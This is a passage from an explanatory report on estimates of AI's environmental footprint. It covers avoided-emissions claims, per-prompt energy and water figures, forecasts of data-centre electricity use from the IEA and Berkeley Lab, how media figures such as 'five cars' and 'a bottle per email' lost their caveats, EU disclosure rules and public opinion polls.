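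Joshi also classified 154 claims of climate benefits in eight documents from the IEA, Microsoft, Google and academic researchers. Only 26% cited published academic papers and 36% cited nothing, though a claim without a citation may still be true. He classed 97% as concerning traditional AI, such as forecasting and image recognition, and only four claims as concerning consumer chatbots. His definition of traditional AI includes specialised chatbots, such as one trained only on climate reports, which raises the 97% somewhat. He counted claims rather than tonnes of emissions avoided.

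Even so, his distinction matters for the counterfactual. If a power company could run a wind-forecasting model without anyone building a chatbot, the emissions that model saves don't offset the chatbot's. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) similarly argues that the environmental benefit of one application shouldn't be credited to all AI infrastructure.

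Google's claim about rooftop solar shows how much the reference scenario can change a result. Its 2025 environmental report compared 6 million tonnes of avoided emissions with the roughly 1,000 tonnes from running its AI mapping tool for solar installers. Joshi points out that the 6 million tonnes are the savings from all the solar installations that the tool assisted, including those that owners would have built without it. If only 1% of the savings depended on the tool, it avoided 60,000 tonnes, which is still about 60 times its own emissions. Google uses a stricter test for its own operations. Its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) defines their avoided emissions by comparison with a scenario in which the company took no action.

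AI's emissions come first, and many of the promised savings come later. According to a study described in Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026), rapid growth could add almost 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before AI's savings begin to outweigh its footprint. The framework in Sterman and Turliuk's *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) includes such delays, as well as AI's potential to speed up economic growth. MIT Sloan (2026) adds in its summary of their work that later savings do not undo the harm from extra warming in the meantime. The time-aware framework instead discounts later tonnes by 3% a year. At that rate, offsetting a tonne emitted today takes about 1.34 tonnes of savings ten years from now.

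The choice of method can change such results greatly. When Cook and colleagues recalculated a published case and varied its main inputs, they found the estimate "highly sensitive to methodological choices". They conclude that current frameworks are not accurate enough, especially about indirect effects, to guide decisions on AI's environmental impact. The International Telecommunication Union says it is preparing a standard that should allow comparisons between AI and non-AI ways of doing the same job.

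### Does one person's abstention matter?

In the short run, skipping one prompt saves less than the 0.24 Wh that Google estimates a prompt uses. That figure includes idle machines, which stay on anyway, and a chip that processes requests in batches uses almost as much power with one fewer request.

Not using a model doesn't undo the emissions from training it. An inventory can assign each query a share of those emissions, but researchers disagree about which emissions to include. *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* notes that the final training run accounted for 50% of emissions in one project and 4% in another. The share per query also falls as more people use the model, although the training emissions stay the same.

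Over a longer period, the average becomes a better guide because companies buy servers to meet expected demand. If a company adds one server for every 100,000 daily queries, a user who gives up ten queries a day will probably change nothing, but has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the next server unnecessary. The expected saving is one ten-thousandth of a server, the same as the user's average share. The real saving may be smaller if chips are scarce and the company gives the spare capacity to another customer.

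Ten median prompts a day emit about 0.34 kg of carbon dioxide a year at the location-based rate. ImpactAlpha argues that many other environmental campaigns deserve priority over persuading people to stop using chatbots. That figure makes the argument reasonable for people who send ordinary text prompts, but it is less convincing for developers who run coding agents all day.

The main objection is that small shares add up. If a billion people each sent ten median prompts a day, the prompts would emit about 340,000 tonnes a year, and probably more, because the mean is higher than the median. Elsworth and colleagues accept the point and write that the "immense scale of user adoption" makes further reductions imperative. Training, agents and other heavy uses add to the total. By 2030, AI servers in the United States could emit 24 to 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to research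 summarised by Oxford's Environmental Change Institute.

Both sides can be right. A user whose individual share is small probably has better ways to reduce emissions, but whether companies or governments should act on the total is a separate question. Companies and governments also have more effective options than not using AI. Best practices, including better choices of site and electricity supply, could cut the projected emissions by up to 73%, according to The Next Web's *How many cars' worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?*.

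### Choosing a comparison

The projected emissions of American AI servers equal those of 5 to 10 million cars, and their projected water footprint equals the household use of 6 to 10 million Americans. Google compared the energy used by one prompt with that used by nine seconds of television. These comparisons make unfamiliar units easier to picture, but the impression each gives depends on the object chosen.

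Ren compared data centres' water use with leaking pipes and with Rhode Island's public supply, the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing reported. The same total looks small in the first comparison and large in the second, because almost any single industry looks small next to a national total, while a large one can easily exceed the needs of a small state. Neither comparison shows what would change if the data centres closed. Closing them would not fix the pipes, and it would not give Rhode Island more water unless the data centres and the state drew on the same supply.

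A comparison helps people decide whether to use AI when it shows what they would otherwise do. People who skip a prompt might run a web search or spend ten more minutes on a 30-watt laptop. The laptop would use 5 Wh in that time, about 20 times as much as the median Gemini prompt, but the prompt saves that energy only if they then switch the laptop off. A comparison with nine seconds of television is less useful, because people who skip a prompt don't usually turn off the television instead.

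## How have forecasts of total electricity use fared?

Forecasts of data centres' electricity use have been both too high and too low. Around 2010, analysts expected steep growth, but more efficient equipment offset most of it. In 2022, a team led by Google researchers expected the emissions from training AI to level off, just before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI data centres. Current forecasts show consumption rising fast, but two leading ones differ by about half on how much electricity American data centres will use in 2030.

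### A boom that efficiency absorbed

Forecasters in 2010 expected the world's data centres to use 70% more energy by 2018. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues found in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that the increase was only about 6%, although computing capacity grew by 550%. IFLScience reported that earlier warnings about the internet's electricity use were often based on old energy figures scaled up with the growth in data, without allowing for more efficient machines.

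Growth of 550% means 6.5 times as much computing, so the energy per unit of computing must have fallen by a factor of about six. Most of that fall came from servers. A typical server's electricity use per computation fell by a factor of four because processors improved and idle machines drew less power. Companies also moved work from their own server rooms to cloud data centres, where machines are busier and cooling takes less energy. Some of these gains are limited, since a company can move a given task to the cloud only once and PUE can't fall below 1.

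The researchers urged governments to act at once to limit future growth in consumption, according to Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020). They did not promise that consumption would stay flat.

The 6% figure was also less certain than it looked. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) notes that nobody compiled official statistics on data centres' energy use, so every total came from a model. *How much energy do data centers use?* reports that one estimate for 2020 from Masanet's group was 196 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a billion kWh), while another research group estimated 400 TWh. Neither fits easily with the IEA's current estimate of 360 TWh for 2023, given in Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). To reach that level, consumption would have had to fall from 400 TWh or grow from 196 TWh by 22% a year, faster than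 it grew in 2025.

### New York City's emissions for one model

A 2021 forecast about a single AI model left out efficiency gains in the same way. Thompson and colleagues warned in the magazine IEEE Spectrum that training a greatly improved model would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. Patterson and colleagues object that the article extrapolated from figures for a single point in time and ignored later improvements in hardware and algorithms. They also trace the forecast to the faulty 2019 estimate behind the "five cars" claim.

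Their own examples show how much the assumption matters. By 2021, Google could match the quality of the 2017 Transformer with 83 times less energy, mainly because of better chips and a better model design. That example holds quality fixed, while the question in the magazine article was what a better model would need. Google's GLaM model is a more direct comparison, because it outperformed GPT-3, which came out about 18 months earlier, and took 2.8 times less energy to train.

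Developers have since used much of the saving to train larger models, so costs have risen, but they remain far below $100 billion. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. If that trend continued, a training run would cost $100 billion around 2032, but this is also an extrapolation.

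### A plateau that has not appeared

Patterson and colleagues made the opposite forecast in the title of their paper, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. The text adds that this will happen during the 2020s if everyone in the field adopts efficient models, specialised chips, cloud data centres and locations with clean electricity.

Their main evidence was that machine learning took a steady 10 to 15% of Google's energy, although it did 70 to 80% of the company's arithmetic. They measured this share in one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. Google's total energy use was growing, so a steady share meant rising consumption. They also cited the 6% figure to argue that data centres' energy use was not rising quickly worldwide, but that figure only covered the years up to 2018. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard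 and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that put US data centres' consumption at roughly 60–80 TWh around 2017 and 150–200 TWh by 2023.

Patterson and colleagues suggested an economic reason for the stability: "everything has a budget", and a limited budget encourages efficient use of computing. The budgets then grew much larger. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that capital investment by five large technology companies, driven by data centres, exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and is set to rise by another 75% in 2026.

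Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company together used 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than the year before. Schön and colleagues report that Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% above their 2019 level. These totals don't refute the forecast, because they cover far more than training and the forecast could still come true by 2030. No company publishes figures over time for training alone, which could show whether the forecast is right.

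However, the available estimates suggest that training energy will not plateau. Smith and colleagues assume that training took about 35% of the power used by American AI servers in 2024 and will take about 20% in 2030. Training energy would then fall only if the servers' total power use grew less than 1.75-fold, but the IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres worldwide to more than triple between 2025 and 2030. Emissions could still grow more slowly than energy use if grids become cleaner.

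The forecast's condition about best practices doesn't explain its failure either. Google developed or adopted all four practices, and its electricity use still rose 37% in 2025. Efficiency improved as Patterson and colleagues expected, but they underestimated how much more computing companies would want to buy.

### What current forecasts expect

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which produces the main American estimates, predicted in a 2016 report that data centres' electricity demand would stay flat, according to *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*. By 2024 the laboratory estimated that demand had tripled in a decade. It put consumption in 2023 at 176 TWh, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and projected that this share would reach 6.7 to 12% by 2028. The headline of RTO Insider's *Berkeley Lab* included only the 12% figure.

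The laboratory's June 2026 update, by Smith and colleagues, slightly lowered the estimates for past years because chip companies had shipped fewer AI processors than reported earlier. It also extended the forecast to 2030, when data centres would use 11.8% of American electricity, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3%. The central estimate for 2028 is 464 TWh, in the middle of the earlier range.

The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected in 2025 that data centres would use about 945 TWh a year worldwide by 2030. The agency's 2026 report gives the same figure, nearly double the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025.

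| Data-centre electricity (TWh) | 2024 | 2025 | 2030, central | 2030, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, IEA | 416 | 485 | 945 | 833–1,008 |
| United States, IEA | 183 | 224 | 426 | not given |
| United States, Berkeley | 192 | about 234 | 649 | 521–843 |

The Berkeley model estimates that electricity use will grow another 29% in 2026, to about 302 TWh. Both groups calculate all of these recent totals rather than metering them. They multiply the number of servers that manufacturers ship by an average power draw, then add storage, networking and the building's overhead.

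The IEA found that data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with its projection. This is weak confirmation, because the 2025 figure comes from the same kind of model as the forecast, and the large operators had not yet reported their consumption for that year. Even for 2024, the four big companies' 110 TWh was only about a quarter of the world total for data centres, and the IEA inferred Amazon's part from its water use.

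Both forecasts depend mainly on the number of AI servers and the power each one draws, so small changes in assumptions about servers have large effects. Smith and colleagues assume that an AI server draws 20% of its maximum power while it waits for work, but some industry experts told them the share could reach 50%. Raising the assumed share to 30%, and assuming that servers answering requests are somewhat busier, adds 133 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA estimates all of China's data centres used in 2025. Sales forecasts have also changed, with recent ones cutting the number of AI chips expected in 2030 by as much as half while predicting higher revenue from more powerful chips.

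The IEA and Berkeley figures for the United States nearly agree for 2025, but Berkeley's figure for 2030 is 52% higher than the IEA's. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about server and chip shipments. The two groups also treat bottlenecks differently, which may contribute. The IEA allows for shortages of memory chips and for waits of two to three years for transformers and five to ten years for a grid connection in many places. Smith and colleagues leave out any future change in supply chains, regulation or the availability of power.

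If the Berkeley estimate is right for the United States and the IEA's is right for everywhere else, data centres worldwide will use about 1,170 TWh in 2030, well above the IEA's highest case.

### Less energy per query, more in total

Energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. Both can be true, because total energy is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks. If each task takes a tenth of the energy but people run 15 times as many, the total rises by half:

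0.1 × 15 = 1.5

The figure of 15 is inferred from those two rates and assumes that all tasks are alike. Large AI providers reported that their active users only tripled over the year, so much of the growth probably came from each user running more tasks and more demanding ones. Cheaper computing may have encouraged some of that work, as the rebound argument predicts.

Ordinary text chat accounts for very little of the electricity data centres use. Spencer and Singh calculate that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use roughly 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 Wh each, or less than 1% of the total. If a tenth of those queries were instead agent tasks at 50 Wh, the IEA's rough estimate for an agent that uses a reasoning model, those tasks would use about 18 TWh a year, which is still less than 4%. The rest goes to training, video, other kinds of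 AI and a great deal of computing that isn't AI. The companies that publish energy figures per query have not published a comparable breakdown of how they will use their planned capacity.

A company can't show that AI's total electricity use is negligible by citing 0.24 Wh per prompt. Critics can't attribute all of the 945 TWh forecast for data centres in 2030 to chatbots either, because data centres also host websites, store files and run companies' ordinary software. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, roughly half the total. In 2025 they used about 150 TWh, less than a third of that year's total. That already exceeds the 85 to 134 TWh that de Vries forecast for AI in 2027 and that the global water projection relies on, although the two categories differ.

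The electricity used by "AI-focused" data centres only approximates AI's use, because some AI runs on ordinary servers elsewhere. The Berkeley model counts servers instead of buildings, and projects that AI servers will use 55% of American data centres' electricity in 2030. If data centres use 11.8% of the country's electricity that year, as projected, AI servers would use about 6.5%, plus a share of the electricity for cooling and networking.

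## How do estimates lose their caveats and outlive their corrections?

In April 2025, most news articles found in a search for ChatGPT's energy consumption gave a precise figure without warning that it was uncertain. The best-known figures originally came with conditions, such as a range, a boundary or the words "at most", but lost them as tweets, graphics, industry reports and academic papers repeated the figures. Corrections followed, but many lost their own conditions too, and the old figures were still circulating in 2026.

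### A count of 100 news articles

Luccioni and colleagues searched Google News for "ChatGPT energy consumption" and classified 100 articles published up to 11 April 2025.

| Content of the article | Share |
|---|---|
| 3 Wh per query, or ten times a Google search | 53% |
| Another precise figure for ChatGPT queries | 22% |
| Figures for data centres as a whole | 11% |
| Other topics, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek | 8% |
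| A call for transparency or caution | 5% |

The first two groups make up the 75% of articles that, according to the paper, relayed an estimate without mentioning uncertainty or citing a source. Articles in the second group compared ChatGPT's consumption with that of households or light bulbs, and Luccioni and colleagues think these comparisons were probably based on the same 3 Wh estimate. Nine of the 100 articles also repeated the "five cars" claim about training.

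These shares come from Google results for one phrase, which favours articles that contain an energy figure, so they don't describe news coverage of AI in general. One of the paper's four authors did the media analysis, and the paper reports no second check of the classification. The shares add up to 99%, and each article seems to fall into a single group. It is unclear which group an article went into if it gave the 3 Wh figure and also warned that it was rough.

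The 53% is also weak evidence that journalists ignored a correction. Epoch AI published its estimate of 0.3 Wh only in February 2025, and the paper doesn't give the articles' dates, so many may have come out earlier. The nine articles that repeated the "five cars" figure are better evidence. Google's researchers corrected that figure in 2021 and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so any article about ChatGPT that used it came after the correction.

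### How a figure sheds its conditions

The "five cars" figure reached the press through social media. According to Luccioni and colleagues, one of the 2019 paper's authors publicised the paper with a tweet that included a table showing the figure. The paper was written for specialists, who could tell a search for a new model design from an ordinary training run, but the tweet spread well beyond them, and MIT Technology Review and Forbes picked up the story.

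*Training a Single Artificial-Intelligence Model Can Emit as Much Carbon*, published in JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, repeats the opening of the MIT Technology Review article. It describes an assessment of "several common large AI models" and adds that "the process" can emit more than 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide. Strubell and colleagues did assess several common models, but their figure of 626,155 pounds was only for the neural architecture search. Putting the two facts side by side makes the figure seem to apply to all the models.

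Verma and Tan's Washington Post article, *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, included caveats, but they were missing from its most memorable part, the opening graphic of the bottle. The article said that AI's exact burden on the environment is "nearly impossible to quantify" and, as Masley acknowledges, made clear that much of the water was used off site. Masley reports that many people who saw only the graphic thought the data centre itself used all the water. At the average American rates in Ren's earlier paper, cooling would account for about 13% of the water.

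Short summaries then had the same omissions as the graphic. Fresh Water News' *Briefly* told readers in Colorado that cooling chatbots' servers takes an immense amount of water and that a "study found" one email consumes a bottle. It didn't mention the uncertainty or the power plants. Futurism repeated an estimate that if one in ten working Americans used ChatGPT to write one email a week, those emails would use 435 million litres of water and 121,517 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. The electricity figure is given to six digits, although it comes from multiplying a rough estimate of 140 Wh per email.

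Masley's list of outlets that repeated the figure includes a Tom's Hardware headline with "up to 3 bottles" for 100 words. That is probably the result for Washington State, where Ren's earlier paper also found an unusually high rate.

The tenfold comparison with a Google search gained authority from the institutions that repeated it. De Vries had written "at most" 2.9 Wh. *Powering Intelligence* (2024), a report by EPRI, a non-profit that does research for the electricity industry, dropped the "at most". Its opening list of key messages gives the 2.9 Wh figure and the tenfold comparison without a source. The body of the report credits an outside publication and gives figures for other AI services that match those in de Vries's commentary.

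The borrowed figure soon looked like EPRI's own result. Axios' *AI data center demand poised to juice U.S. power needs* (2024) presented it as a "stunning stat" that "EPRI finds". The Star's *Power grab* (2024), a story from the German news agency dpa, credited the comparison to reports by EPRI and Goldman Sachs. The International Energy Agency had used the same 2.9 Wh in January 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI may eventually consume a quarter of America's power by 2030*. Figures identical to one decimal place more likely come from a shared source than from three separate calculations, but to a reader they look like agreement among three respected institutions.

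EPRI gave the 2.9 Wh figure as an illustration, and Axios put it alongside EPRI's forecasts, which did not depend on it. For the forecasts, EPRI assumed that data centres' total electricity use would grow by 3.7% to 15% a year. It also warned that efficiency gains had largely offset earlier growth in computing.

By 2022, more than 1,000 academic papers had also cited the 2019 study as a source for machine learning's carbon emissions, according to Patterson and colleagues. They list seven of these papers and identify two that mistook the one-off search for ordinary training. One of the two was a critique of published estimates of computing's effect on the climate. Patterson and colleagues don't estimate how many of the other papers made the same mistake, so the citation count doesn't show how often researchers misread the estimate.

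### Missing data and the guesses that replace it

Journalists and researchers would need such estimates less if developers published their own. Luccioni and colleagues classified 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025 by how much their developers had disclosed. They counted a disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, and as indirect if it published information, such as the amount of computing used in training, that let outsiders make an estimate.

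Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models. Developers then released more commercial models and gave fewer details about them, and by early 2025 most new models again had no disclosure at all.

The paper also examined OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. In May 2025, language models with no environmental disclosure accounted for 84% of the tokens used there, those with indirect disclosure for 14% and those with direct disclosure for 2%. Only one of the 20 most-used models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had direct disclosure. These shares may not hold for the public's use of AI, because most people use chatbots through the companies' own apps. Even direct disclosure may not include what users want to know, such as how much energy a query takes. Meta's figures for Llama cover only training.

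In February 2025 a LinkedIn post claimed that using GPT-4 ten times a day for a year emits as much carbon dioxide as a flight from New York to Paris. Science Feedback traced the claim to an article in the French outlet Vert, which had used the EcoLogits calculator. The calculator carries a warning that its results are less precise for models whose developers keep details secret, and the post called the calculation "imperfect". Science Feedback pointed out that people can easily drop these caveats when they share the comparison.

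The result also depended on choices that the comparison didn't show. Vert assumed a "small conversation" each time, which gave 992 kg of carbon dioxide a year. Choosing "write a tweet" in the same calculator gave 124 kg. Online calculators put the flight at 322 to 1,000 kg. The lowest figure counts only the fuel burned, while EcoLogits also counts making the equipment.

The fact-check quoted a computer scientist who thought the calculator's result probably had the right order of magnitude, because it was consistent with published research. That consistency was weak evidence, since published estimates can agree and still be wrong if they all extrapolate from the same few open models. EcoLogits' estimate for an email has since fallen sharply.

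Since May 2025, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have each published a per-query figure, but the figures aren't comparable, so they don't provide a single number to replace the guesses.

### Will European rules fill the gap?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. Developers keep this documentation for regulators and do not have to publish it, so even full compliance would not give journalists a figure to print. Developers of models launched before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*.

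Compliance may also be partial. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained in October 2025 that the code of practice for these models excuses developers who lack energy data. He argued that this contradicts the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The European Commission had replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The ombudswoman closed her inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, 2026, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*).

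The Commission is also working on how to measure AI's energy use. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reports that it consulted developers in spring 2026 for a study that could support a public energy label. A label would help users more than confidential documents, but the AI Act provides no legal basis for one, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission has so far relied mainly on talks with companies to secure compliance with the Act.

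Separately, in September 2026 the EU proposed a system of sustainability labels for data centres, to be followed by minimum performance standards, according to Holt (2026) in *The EU will force data centers to disclose their energy and water*. The headline's "will" is stronger than the article's summary, which describes a proposal. Ten days later, Hale (2026) reported in *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* that most data centres still withheld their water and electricity figures. In *Data Centre Silence* (2026), the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports accuses EU leaders of siding with technology companies against the public's right to know, and describes a legal challenge to obtain the data.

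### What happened to the corrections?

Old figures have continued to appear long after they were corrected. In December 2023, more than two years after Google's researchers published their correction, Fortune (2023) wrote that training a single AI model can emit as much as five cars. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, criticised journalists for basing headlines on that figure "despite its narrow use case". But it made the same mistake in its own summary, describing the emissions from the search as those of "training the model in question".

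The bottle-of-water estimate has also persisted. Masley lists 11 outlets that repeated it, including Fortune and the fact-checking site Snopes. Three of them published it in 2026, Business Energy UK in January and Newsweek and Katie Couric Media in February. In a July 2026 conversation published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Masley still called it a "really popular statistic". By then people were applying it to any chatbot prompt, although the Post's figure was for a 100-word email written with GPT-4.

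Masley's list records no correction by any of the 11 outlets. The clearest example of an amended text is *Empire of AI*, where Hao could fix the passage on Chilean water use because the mistake was factual and the text was hers. An outlet that accurately reported the Post's estimate may see nothing in its article to correct, even though Ren no longer applies the figure to current systems.

Even an author who wants to correct an error can miss some of the places where it appears. Masley's own essay on AI and water compared data centres' consumption with that of the American steel industry. He later concluded that his source for the steel figure had mistaken withdrawals for consumption, and he added notes saying so beside a chart and one of the comparisons. Another passage still uses the figure without a warning.

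Corrections also lose their caveats. Epoch AI gave a wide range around its 0.3 Wh estimate. PC Gamer's *New research says ChatGPT likely consumes '10 times less' energy* kept the word "likely", but its headline also said a query uses "about the same as Google search", a comparison that depends on Google's 2009 figure for a search. The abstract of Patterson and colleagues' 2022 paper states that earlier estimates of emissions were "off 100x-100,000x". Those figures appear to be rounded from the 88-fold and 120,000-fold gaps for the "five cars" estimate. The abstract doesn't mention that an actual mistake about the neural architecture search explains only a factor of 18.7.

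A correction can also mislead when it gives no replacement figure. In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, Masley criticises a report in The Verge about Google's "five drops" of water per prompt. The report quoted experts who called the figure misleading because it left out water used by power plants, but it never gave a total that included that water. The only other per-prompt figure in the report was 50 mL, from Ren's research, which a reader could easily take as the true one. Masley calculated the total with power plants' water included as 1.62 mL, or about 32 drops, assuming the prompt used 0.3 Wh of energy. With Google's own figure of 0.24 Wh, the total would be about 1.3 mL.

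Psychologists call it the "continued influence effect" when people keep reasoning from a claim after learning that it is false. But many people who repeat the AI figures have probably never seen the correction, and this simpler explanation may account for much of the figures' persistence. The "five cars" claim spread in a headline, while its correction appeared in a technical paper. The count of 100 articles can't show how quickly a correction takes hold, because it covers a single search. Repeating the search every few months and recording each article's date would show whether the share of articles with the 3 Wh figure is falling.

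### Counter-figures travel the same way

Figures that make AI's footprint look small lose their caveats too. Altman's 0.34 Wh was for the "average" ChatGPT query. In February 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported it as the energy that "each" query takes. The article added that the figure predates GPT-5 and that some requests use more energy than others, but it didn't mention that Altman had published no method.

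Altman went further on water at a summit in India that month. "Water is totally fake; it used to be true," he said, according to Business Today (2026). He was rightly rejecting a claim that each query uses 17 gallons (about 64 litres), which is more than 120 times the Post's figure. He said OpenAI's data centres no longer rely on evaporative cooling, but that doesn't reduce the water used to generate their electricity. Altman's own 2025 estimate was small but not zero, at about 0.3 mL per query.

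His answer also doesn't apply to the whole industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a report by the water technology company Xylem and the research firm Global Water Intelligence, which found that 56% of data centres worldwide still use some form of evaporative cooling. The article also repeats the report's projection that AI's water use will grow by about 30 trillion litres through 2050, but doesn't specify whether that means withdrawal or consumption.

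Masley calls the water issue "fake" in the title of his essay, but he qualifies that claim in the text. He writes only about the United States, accepts that a data centre can strain a local water system, and describes the problems with AI's electricity use as "very real". He also says that a data centre seems to have contributed to higher water costs in Newton County, Georgia. People who repeat only the title leave out these caveats, much as people who shared the Post's graphic left out the power plants.

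The essay's best-known kind of comparison, with small towns, also counts only the water used in data centres. On that basis, Masley estimates that AI consumes about 0.008% of America's fresh water. He also gives an estimate that includes the water used by power plants, about 0.04%. Both estimates assume that AI accounts for 20% of data centres' water use, a figure to which he attaches "large error bars".

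### Who gains from which number?

The people who produce these estimates worry about how others will use them. Lenoir and Parker (2025), in *Statactivism Up and Down the Stack*, interviewed nine of them in 2024: four in industry, three in public policy and two at non-profits. One, from a French non-profit, complained that companies "hide behind the need for measurement" to put off action, and that selling measurement tools has become a business. Another, at a technology company, thought that official indicators narrow the discussion to efficiency and leave out whether a company should change what it sells. Nine people, six of them in France, can't represent the whole field, but their accounts show that companies can use the demand for better numbers to delay action.

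A researcher at a large technology company had the opposite concern, that developers currently see no figure for emissions. The researcher thought any figure would do, because "as long as the number is not zero, then it's more accurate". A rough figure may well make developers think about energy, but it can be less accurate than zero. Masley's reconstruction suggests that GPT-4 used between 0.5 and 2.6 Wh to write an email. If so, an estimate of zero would have been wrong by at most 2.6 Wh, while the Post's estimate of 140 Wh was wrong by at least 137 Wh.

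Most people who publish these figures have something to gain from them. AI companies benefit when their products look efficient, and campaigners and news outlets get more attention with alarming numbers. EPRI works for an industry that sells electricity, and Xylem sells water technology. Critics such as Masley attract readers by showing that a famous figure is wrong, and researchers win citations and funding when a problem seems important.

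These interests don't reliably predict who is wrong. Google benefited from its correction of "five cars", but the correction was sound. Masley argues that AI uses little water, yet his total for Gemini was too high by his own method. Ren's team sometimes produced figures that were too high, but it was right to object to Google's comparison of cooling water with total water.

A source's interest in an estimate can help show which choices to check. For a company's figure, these include what it counts, whether it uses a median and how it treats clean-energy purchases. For a campaigner's figure, they include the age of the data and any multiplication by millions of users. Luccioni and colleagues recommend that organisations ask AI suppliers for standardised measurements such as the AI Energy Score, which two of them helped create. The score's tests run one request at a time, which overstates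 the energy a busy service uses. That is a reason to examine the score before adopting it, but it doesn't weaken their evidence that developers are disclosing less.

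## What do the numbers, and the caveats on them, do to beliefs?

Americans have become much more worried about AI's environmental impact, but little evidence connects that worry to the famous figures. Survey researchers have rarely asked whether people know them. In experiments, a short message about AI's energy use shifted opinions immediately, and an energy label could change which model people chose. These experiments did not compare a large figure with a small one. Research on other subjects suggests that giving a numerical range with a figure reduces trust in its source only slightly.

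### Do people know the figures?

For *From Perception to Action* (2026), Patkar, Rani and colleagues asked 77 people in spring 2025 how much energy a ChatGPT query uses compared with a Google search. The most common answer was five times as much (48.1%), followed by ten times as much (32.5%). Two people thought the amounts were equal, and five said they didn't know.

The 32.5% may have read the "ten times" claim or guessed. Nearly all the answers fall on a few round multiples, which suggests people chose from a list. The researchers recruited through mailing lists, LinkedIn and emails to chatbot users, and about two-thirds of the respondents worked in education, research or software, so the percentages can't be generalized to the public.

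The paper reports that 88.3% of respondents misjudged AI's energy use, but the right answer to the question comparing an AI query with a search is disputed. Patkar and colleagues estimate that a search uses about 0.04 Wh and a query 0.30 to 0.40 Wh, or 7.5 to 10 times as much, so the people who answered "ten times" were close. If a search uses 0.3 Wh, as Google estimated in 2009, the two people who answered "equal" were right.

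Respondents also estimated how many ChatGPT queries use as much energy as fully charging an iPhone 14. About a quarter answered 100 and another quarter answered 50. A full charge takes roughly 13 Wh, so these answers imply 0.13 or 0.26 Wh per query, less than a tenth of the 3 Wh behind the "ten times" claim. At least 24 of the 77 respondents must have given one of these answers and also said that a query uses five or ten times as much energy as a Google search. People who repeat that comparison may therefore have no particular amount of energy in mind.

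Few Americans had heard the water claim by May 2023, when Verasight polled 1,000 adults for *Most Americans don't realize ChatGPT conversations use water*. Asked whether they knew that an average conversation with ChatGPT takes about 16 ounces of water, 9.6% said yes, 65.6% said no, and 24.8% chose "What's ChatGPT?"

That question presents the claim as a fact. People who had heard it and doubted it had no suitable answer, and some of those who said yes may have wanted to seem informed. Everyone who hadn't heard the claim learned it from the question. Sixteen ounces is about 473 mL, close to the bottle that Ren's team had estimated for 20 to 50 questions, so the wording presented a long exchange as an "average" one. The poll took place more than a year before the Washington Post published its bottle-per-email estimate, and it can't show how many people know the claim now.

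### What do the large polls measure?

National polls ask how people feel about AI's impact and about data centres, but don't test what they know. In an October 2025 poll by AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC), 41% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment (AP-NORC, *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment*, 2025). EPIC (2025) reports less concern about meat production (29%), cryptocurrency (29%) and air travel (23%).

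Livestock farming emits many times as much greenhouse gas as all the world's data centres, so the ranking doesn't follow current emissions. But people may have been thinking of AI's rapid growth or its effects on local water, and the question allowed for both. Concern about AI rose further over the following year, according to PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

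Views of data centres changed faster. Pew Research Center surveyed 8,512 adults in January 2026 and 10,548 in July and August. Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, compares the shares who called data centres "mostly bad" in five areas:

| Mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
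| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 9 |

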